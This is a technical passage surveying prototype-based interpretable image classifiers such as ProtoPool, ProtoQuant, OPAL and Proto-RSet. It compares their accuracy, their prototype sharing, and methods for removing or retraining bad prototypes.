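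Cosine prototypes were easier to train in this comparison. With ResNet-50, they needed about 30 passes through the data, compared with 200 for Euclidean ones. Their accuracy also changed little when Li, Rudolf and colleagues varied the number of prototypes or coordinates, whereas Euclidean accuracy fell. With ViT-B16, a transformer encoder, cosine prototypes reached 69.2% accuracy and Gaussian ones 4.2%. Cosine similarity is therefore a sensible default, and HyperPG's gain of about two points on birds and flowers hardly justifies explanations that are harder to understand.

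### How many prototypes, and who owns them

In ProtoPNet, each class has its own ten prototypes. This keeps explanations clear, since a match with a sparrow prototype counts as evidence for a sparrow. But many species have yellow feathers, and the network has to learn a separate yellow-feather prototype for each.

ProtoPool lets classes share. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, gave it a pool of 202 prototypes for the birds and ten slots per species. As in Shared-PW-Net, training gradually narrows each slot to one prototype. The share of prototype i in a slot is

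yᵢ = exp((qᵢ + ηᵢ)/τ) / Σₘ exp((qₘ + ηₘ)/τ)

where q holds the slot's learned scores, η is random noise, and a small τ pushes the largest share towards 1.

An extra loss sums the cosine similarities between the slots' shares to keep a class from putting the same prototype in several slots. Two slots with shares (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) add 0.99 to this loss, whereas (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9) add only 0.01. After training, projection moves each prototype to the nearest patch from any class that uses it.

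ProtoPool also combines a prototype's patch scores differently, by subtracting the average score from the highest. Rymarczyk and colleagues call the result focal similarity. In the earlier example with four patches, A's prototype had scores of 0.69, 3.93, 1.61 and 1.11, so its focal similarity is 3.93 − 1.84 ≈ 2.10. B's prototype matched all four patches moderately well, and its score drops from 2.49 to 0.55. Subtracting the average therefore discourages prototypes that match the whole background. Focal similarity made almost no difference to accuracy. Forty online workers rated the highlighted features 3.66 out of 5 for salience with it and 2.85 without it, though salient features don't necessarily help a person judge the prediction.

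| Network, with ResNet-34 | Prototypes for birds | Birds | Prototypes for cars | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool | 202 | 80.3% | 195 | 89.3% |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7% | 480 | 86.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 1,655 | 79.5% | 1,960 | 86.1% |
| TesNet | 2,000 | 82.7% | 1,960 | 92.6% |

ProtoPShare merges the prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet so that classes can share them. ProtoPool, which also shares prototypes between classes, used about an eighth as many as ProtoPNet on birds and a tenth as many on cars, without losing accuracy. TesNet, whose classes don't share prototypes, was still more accurate than ProtoPool, by 2.4 points on birds and 3.3 on cars. Because these networks also differ in other ways, the table shows that sharing can work but doesn't establish that it improves accuracy.

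How well prototype sharing works depends on the details of training. With a ResNet-50 encoder, removing the loss on slots lowered ProtoPool's accuracy on cars from 88.9% to 86.8%. Replacing the noisy shares with an ordinary softmax lowered it to 64.5%, and doing both lowered it to 30.8%.

A smaller pool of prototypes mainly saves the reader effort, since prototypes take up little memory. With 128 coordinates each, 2,000 prototypes contain 256,000 numbers, while a ResNet-50 encoder has 23.5 million. In tests by Soria and colleagues, ProtoPool also needed far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet to guarantee a prediction. But a shared prototype is less specific. For example, nine car models share a prototype of a convex tailgate, and although most are luxury cars, one is a Fiat 500.

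It is also unclear how much classes share prototypes. Rymarczyk and colleagues report that each car prototype serves 2.73 classes on average. But 196 car classes with ten slots each have 1,960 slots for 195 prototypes, or about ten classes per prototype. Either many slots are empty or repeat a prototype within the same class, or the published average is wrong.

Beyond a modest number, adding prototypes makes explanations longer without making predictions better. Two newer networks provide cleaner tests of this, both with a ConvNeXt-Tiny encoder on birds. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo et al., 2026) changed only the number of prototypes per class. Accuracy was 81.3% with one, 85.2% with three, 85.6% with five and 84.5% with ten, and at ten some prototypes landed on the background. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel et al., 2026) changed the size of a pool of prototypes that all classes share. Accuracy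 was 86.0% with a pool of 500, 87.7% with 4,000 and 87.4% with 128,000.

### Tying prototypes to data without a projection stage

Projection barely changes ProtoPool's accuracy. With ResNet-34, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 80.3% on birds and rose slightly on cars. But projection requires training in stages, since any later change to the encoder undoes the match. ProtoQuant avoids this by freezing the encoder, and OPAL by fixing the prototypes.

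ProtoQuant starts from a trained classifier and replaces its readout. In the first stage, it learns a pool of vectors called a codebook, with roughly ten codes per class as a rule of thumb. Each patch of a training image goes to the code with the highest cosine similarity, and gradient descent moves that code towards the patch:

codebook loss = average ‖z − c‖² over all patches z, where c is the code assigned to z

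This stage uses no class labels. If the codes are (1, 1) and (4, 2), a patch at (1, 2) has cosine similarities to them of 0.95 and 0.80, so it goes to the first code. A patch at (2, 3) also goes to the first code. The loss for these two patches is lowest when that code is at their average, (1.5, 2.5).

The second stage freezes the codebook as well and trains a readout like PIPNet's, in which a softmax turns the cosines at each position into shares. (The main formula multiplies the cosines by a constant, which the appendix sets to 0.1. That would make all the shares nearly equal. Dividing by 0.1 fits the description of sharp competition between codes, so that is probably what the network does.)

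Each of these prototypes is a code that averages patches, so it may not match any actual patch, although Janusz and colleagues call the prototypes grounded in the training data. ProtoQuant displays the training patches nearest to each code without moving the code onto any of them. This leaves the same gap between prototype and displayed patch that Koulogeorge and colleagues found in proto-lm. It should be simple to close the gap in ProtoQuant by projecting each code onto its nearest training patch once, between the two stages. The code would still match that patch afterward because the encoder is frozen.

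OPAL takes the opposite approach. Its prototypes are the axes of the latent space, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), and they never move. The network processes an image in five steps:

1. The encoder outputs a grid of activation vectors.
2. A trainable layer turns each vector into one number per prototype. With five prototypes for each of 200 species, that makes 1,000 numbers.
3. A softmax at each position turns these numbers into shares, so a patch can't fully support two prototypes at once.
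4. The network keeps each prototype's highest share anywhere in the image and scales the resulting list to length 1.
5. It measures the distance from this list to a fixed anchor for each class. The anchor has equal values in the class's own coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The nearest anchor gives the predicted class.

Suppose there are two classes with two prototypes each, and the anchors are (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71). An image with the scaled list (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) is 0.14 from the first anchor and 1.41 from the second. If all the evidence came from one prototype, as in (1, 0, 0, 0), the distance to the first anchor would be 0.77. The loss therefore encourages the network to find several parts of the bird. Carretero and colleagues train everything in one stage with cross-entropy alone.

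Because all the vectors have length 1, the nearest anchor belongs to the class whose highest shares have the largest total. A reader can check an OPAL prediction by adding up five numbers for each class, which is much easier than reading hundreds of ProtoPNet scores. But the vectors OPAL learns are the weights of the layer in step 2, which are not matched to real patches, so OPAL does not compare the image with a training example. The patches it displays are ones that score highly on a prototype. They can show which regions counted and what similar regions look like, but not that the prediction was based on resemblance to a particular example.

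The distances also make poor class probabilities. They range only from 0 to 1.41, and the published formula puts them into the softmax without a scale factor, so even a perfect match with one of 200 species would get a probability of about 2%. The ranking of the classes is unaffected, but anyone who wants a usable confidence score would have to rescale the distances.

### Accuracy in 2026

The table gives results from February 2026 for ProtoQuant and August 2026 for OPAL. In each pair, the first number is for the ordinary classifier and the second is for the prototype version with the same encoder.

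| Method and encoder | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, ResNet-50 | 84.5% → 82.5% | 89.0% → 88.2% | 80.9% → 77.9% |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% → 87.6% | 92.4% → 92.6% | – |
| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small | 86.9% → 86.9% | 89.9% → 91.0% | – |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Large | – | – | 84.1% → 82.9% |
| ProtoQuant, ViT-B/16 | – | – | 80.7% → 80.1% |
| OPAL, ResNet-50 | 72.6% → 80.8% | 71.9% → 84.3% | – |
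| OPAL, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2% → 85.6% | 87.8% → 90.3% | 76.7% → 76.1% |
| OPAL, ConvNeXt-Base | 82.1% → 86.3% | 82.1% → 91.4% | – |

The ImageNet results matter most because earlier prototype networks had performed poorly on its 1,000 varied classes. InfoDisent, another method that keeps the encoder frozen, scored 67.8% on ImageNet with ResNet-50. Most of the newer accuracy losses are about one percentage point or less, though ProtoQuant still loses three points with ResNet-50.

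OPAL matched or beat the ordinary classifier in 39 of 45 comparisons across nine encoders and five datasets, but its largest gains came where the ordinary classifier was weak. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 71.9% on cars in OPAL's tests but 89.0% in ProtoQuant's. OPAL scored 85.6% on birds, below the 88.4% that Janusz and colleagues got from the same encoder without prototypes. OPAL may help when training is short or poorly tuned, but these results don't show that it would improve a well-trained classifier.

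Rankings across methods are even less reliable. Carretero and colleagues place OPAL first on birds, just ahead of ProtoPool's 85.5%. Their baseline is ConvNeXt-Tiny, but ProtoPool's score comes from a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. ProtoQuant's comparison lists ProtoPool at 91.6% on cars, which is the score of five networks combined, while a single network scored 88.9%.

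Accuracy is also a poor measure of the quality of the explanations. When Carretero and colleagues removed both OPAL's softmax and its highest-share step, accuracy on birds fell by only 0.6 points, but the share of prototypes that stayed on one body part fell from 50.5% to 40.3%. Removing the softmax alone made most of a species' prototypes cluster at the same few positions.

ProtoQuant has a similar mismatch between stability and meaning, since its codes are stable but don't stand for body parts any more clearly than ProtoPNet's prototypes. Changing the pixels outside the highlighted region lowered its accuracy on birds by only 1.7 points with ConvNeXt-Tiny, compared with 8.2 for ProtoPNet with ResNet-34. But Janusz and colleagues found that, on average, only 47% of the ten patches most similar to each code showed the same body part, about the same as for ProtoPNet.

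A model's predictions can change even when its similarity scores are stable. In the same test, InfoDisent's scores fell by only 0.11%, but its accuracy dropped from 83.7% to 67.2%.

Shorter explanations reduce accuracy if the encoder stays frozen. With 3,000 codes and no limit on how many each class could use, ProtoQuant was 87.8% accurate on birds. When each class kept only its ten highest-weighted codes, accuracy fell to 67.2%. Further training after this pruning raised it to 86.1%. The information needed to tell species apart was evidently spread over many codes until the further training concentrated it in a few.

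### Which layer to explain

Most designs compare prototypes with activations from the encoder's last layer, which are the most useful for classification but also depend on the largest area of the image. A prototype in an early layer can represent a stripe or a patch of colour, and the reader can be sure that it came from a small region.

MCPNet, which Wang, Wang and Chiu introduced in 2024, places prototypes at several levels of the network. Its explanations can therefore include simple patterns as well as larger ones, and they partly explain layers that other designs leave unexplained. Ordinary layers still connect these levels, however, so matching a stripe in an early layer and a wing in a late one doesn't show that the stripe caused the network to detect the wing.

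Carretero and colleagues include MCPNet in their comparison with ConvNeXt-Tiny:

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | MCPNet | OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 84.2% | 83.5% | 85.6% |
| Cars | 87.8% | 83.2% | 90.3% |
| Cats and dogs | 91.0% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| Dog breeds | 85.3% | 76.5% | 86.9% |
| Flowers | 95.6% | 94.7% | 96.1% |

MCPNet lost little accuracy on three datasets, but 4.6 points on cars and 8.8 on dog breeds. No experiment here removes its extra levels one at a time, so they may not have caused these losses, but they do give the reader more to check. Carretero and colleagues object that its prototypes stand for abstract concepts rather than separate parts, which makes it hard to see which region a high-level prototype responds to.

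A finer grid may be an easier improvement than more levels. The original PIPNet used a 28 by 28 grid, and 93% of the patches closest to a prototype showed the same body part. When Janusz and colleagues trained a version with the usual 7 by 7 grid and most of the encoder frozen, the figure fell to 34%. Both changes probably contributed, but a bird covers only a few cells of a coarse grid, which makes its parts hard to separate.

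### Removing a bad prototype

A trained network usually has some prototypes that show background or duplicate others. Setting a bad prototype's weights to zero is easy but can reduce accuracy, because the remaining weights were fitted with that prototype present. Retraining the whole network takes hours and may not fix the problem.

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method called Proto-RSet. A Rashomon set is the collection of all models that perform nearly as well as the best one. This set is far too complicated to compute for a whole network, so Proto-RSet freezes the encoder and prototypes and considers only the readout weights.

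With everything else frozen, the loss has a single lowest value, at weights w*. Near that point, a standard approximation gives

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where the matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. All the weights whose loss stays below a chosen limit then form an ellipsoid around w*. Removing a prototype means requiring its weight to be zero, which cuts a flat slice through the ellipsoid. Any point in the slice is a good readout without that prototype. If the slice misses the ellipsoid, no such readout exists.

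Suppose two similar prototypes both have a best weight of 1, and H has 0.10 on its diagonal and 0.08 elsewhere. The user accepts a rise in loss of up to 0.03.

| Change | Weights | Rise in loss | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0 | Yes |
| Set the first weight to zero | (0, 1) | 0.050 | No |
| Set it to zero and adjust the second | (0, 1.8) | 0.018 | Yes |

The second prototype can replace most of the first one's contribution to the classification. Similarly, removing one prototype from a real network roughly doubled the weight of another.

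A full ProtoPNet for birds has 400,000 readout weights, so the matrix H would need about 640 gigabytes. Proto-RSet restricts each prototype to contributing to its own class, which leaves 2,000 weights and reduces H to 16 megabytes. (Donnelly and colleagues report 5.12 terabytes and 128 megabytes, but these figures appear to count bits as bytes.) Computing the set took less than 20 minutes for each of 18 combinations of dataset and encoder, and removing a prototype then took at most a few seconds.

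In a user study, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species. The network learned prototypes of the squares. Thirty-one people without special training then removed an average of 81 prototypes each. The table compares Proto-RSet with other ways of removing the same prototypes. ProtoPDebug retrains the network with a loss that penalises them.

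| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | practically none | −6.4 points |
| Refit the readout with a penalty on removed prototypes | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug but only four times as fast as refitting the readout. ProtoPDebug's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points. In separate tests, deleting prototypes and refitting the remaining weights also preserved accuracy. Proto-RSet's main advantages are that it responds immediately and warns the user when a removal would reduce accuracy too much.

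In a network for classifying skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues found ten suspicious prototypes among 21. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet warned that it could find no good readout without the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

They present this as protection against an unreasonable request, but the tenth prototype also appeared to respond to the wrong thing. The method evaluates a readout by its loss on the training data. If those data contain a misleading shortcut, a network that relies on it heavily will seem to need it. Proto-RSet may therefore block a removal in the cases where it is most needed. When a removal is blocked, the user should examine the data rather than accept the prototype.

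### Retraining on human ratings

Proto-RSet can drop a prototype or require a minimum weight for it, but it can't shift a prototype's focus from the branch to the bird. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called R3 that is meant to do this. Online workers rated 700 heatmaps from 1 to 5, mostly by how well the highlighted region overlapped the bird. A second network, the reward model, was trained on 500 of these heatmaps to predict which of two heatmaps people would rate higher, and it was right for 90% of held-out pairs.

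The reward model then guides three changes to a trained ProtoPNet:

- Reweighing moves a poorly rated prototype towards patches from images where it gets a high reward. It maximises the sum of r / (100d + 1), where r is the reward and d the squared distance to the closest patch. At the same distance, an image with a reward of 0.9 pulls three times as hard as one with 0.3.
- Reselection replaces the worst prototypes with random patches from their class that the reward model rates highly.
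- Retraining adjusts the whole network again with ProtoPNet's original losses.

| Encoder | Accuracy before | After the first two changes | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.6% | 50.4% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7% | 58.1% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8% | 62.8% | 79.5% |

The temporary collapse in accuracy shows how closely the encoder and readout depend on the original prototypes. Retraining restores the lost accuracy and usually adds a point or two, but the comparison doesn't include ProtoPNets given the same extra training without ratings, which might have improved as well.

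On average across six networks, the share of each heatmap's strongest region that fell on the bird rose from 73% to 87%. This is good evidence that fewer prototypes highlight the background, but weaker evidence that they stopped using it, because Sacha and colleagues showed that pixels outside the highlighted region can change the score. The raters also judged one image at a time, so the reward model can't detect a prototype that matches the head in one photograph and the wing in another.

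### An order of decisions

Someone who wants to add a prototype layer to an existing network could proceed as follows:

1. Train and tune an ordinary readout on the encoder's activations. Without a strong baseline, there is no way to tell what the prototypes cost.
2. Decide whether readers need to see real examples. If they do, each prototype has to end up as the encoding of one, by hand selection or projection. If they only need to know which regions counted, OPAL's fixed axes are simpler.
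3. Choose a layer whose vectors cover an area about as large as the parts a reader should recognise.
4. Freeze the encoder at first. In ProtoQuant this nearly halved the training time, and it lets a projected prototype keep its meaning. Train the encoder further only if a readable number of prototypes isn't accurate enough.
5. Start with cosine similarity, three to five prototypes per class and weights that can't be negative. Share prototypes if there are many classes with parts in common.
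6. Project the prototypes, refit the readout, and display each match with its weight.
7. Test the explanations before anyone relies on them. Of the 101 core studies in *Deep Prototype Learning*, 26 offer explanations based on parts or cases, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful.
8. Remove bad prototypes by refitting the readout. If accuracy then collapses, look for a shortcut in the training data before retraining the network.
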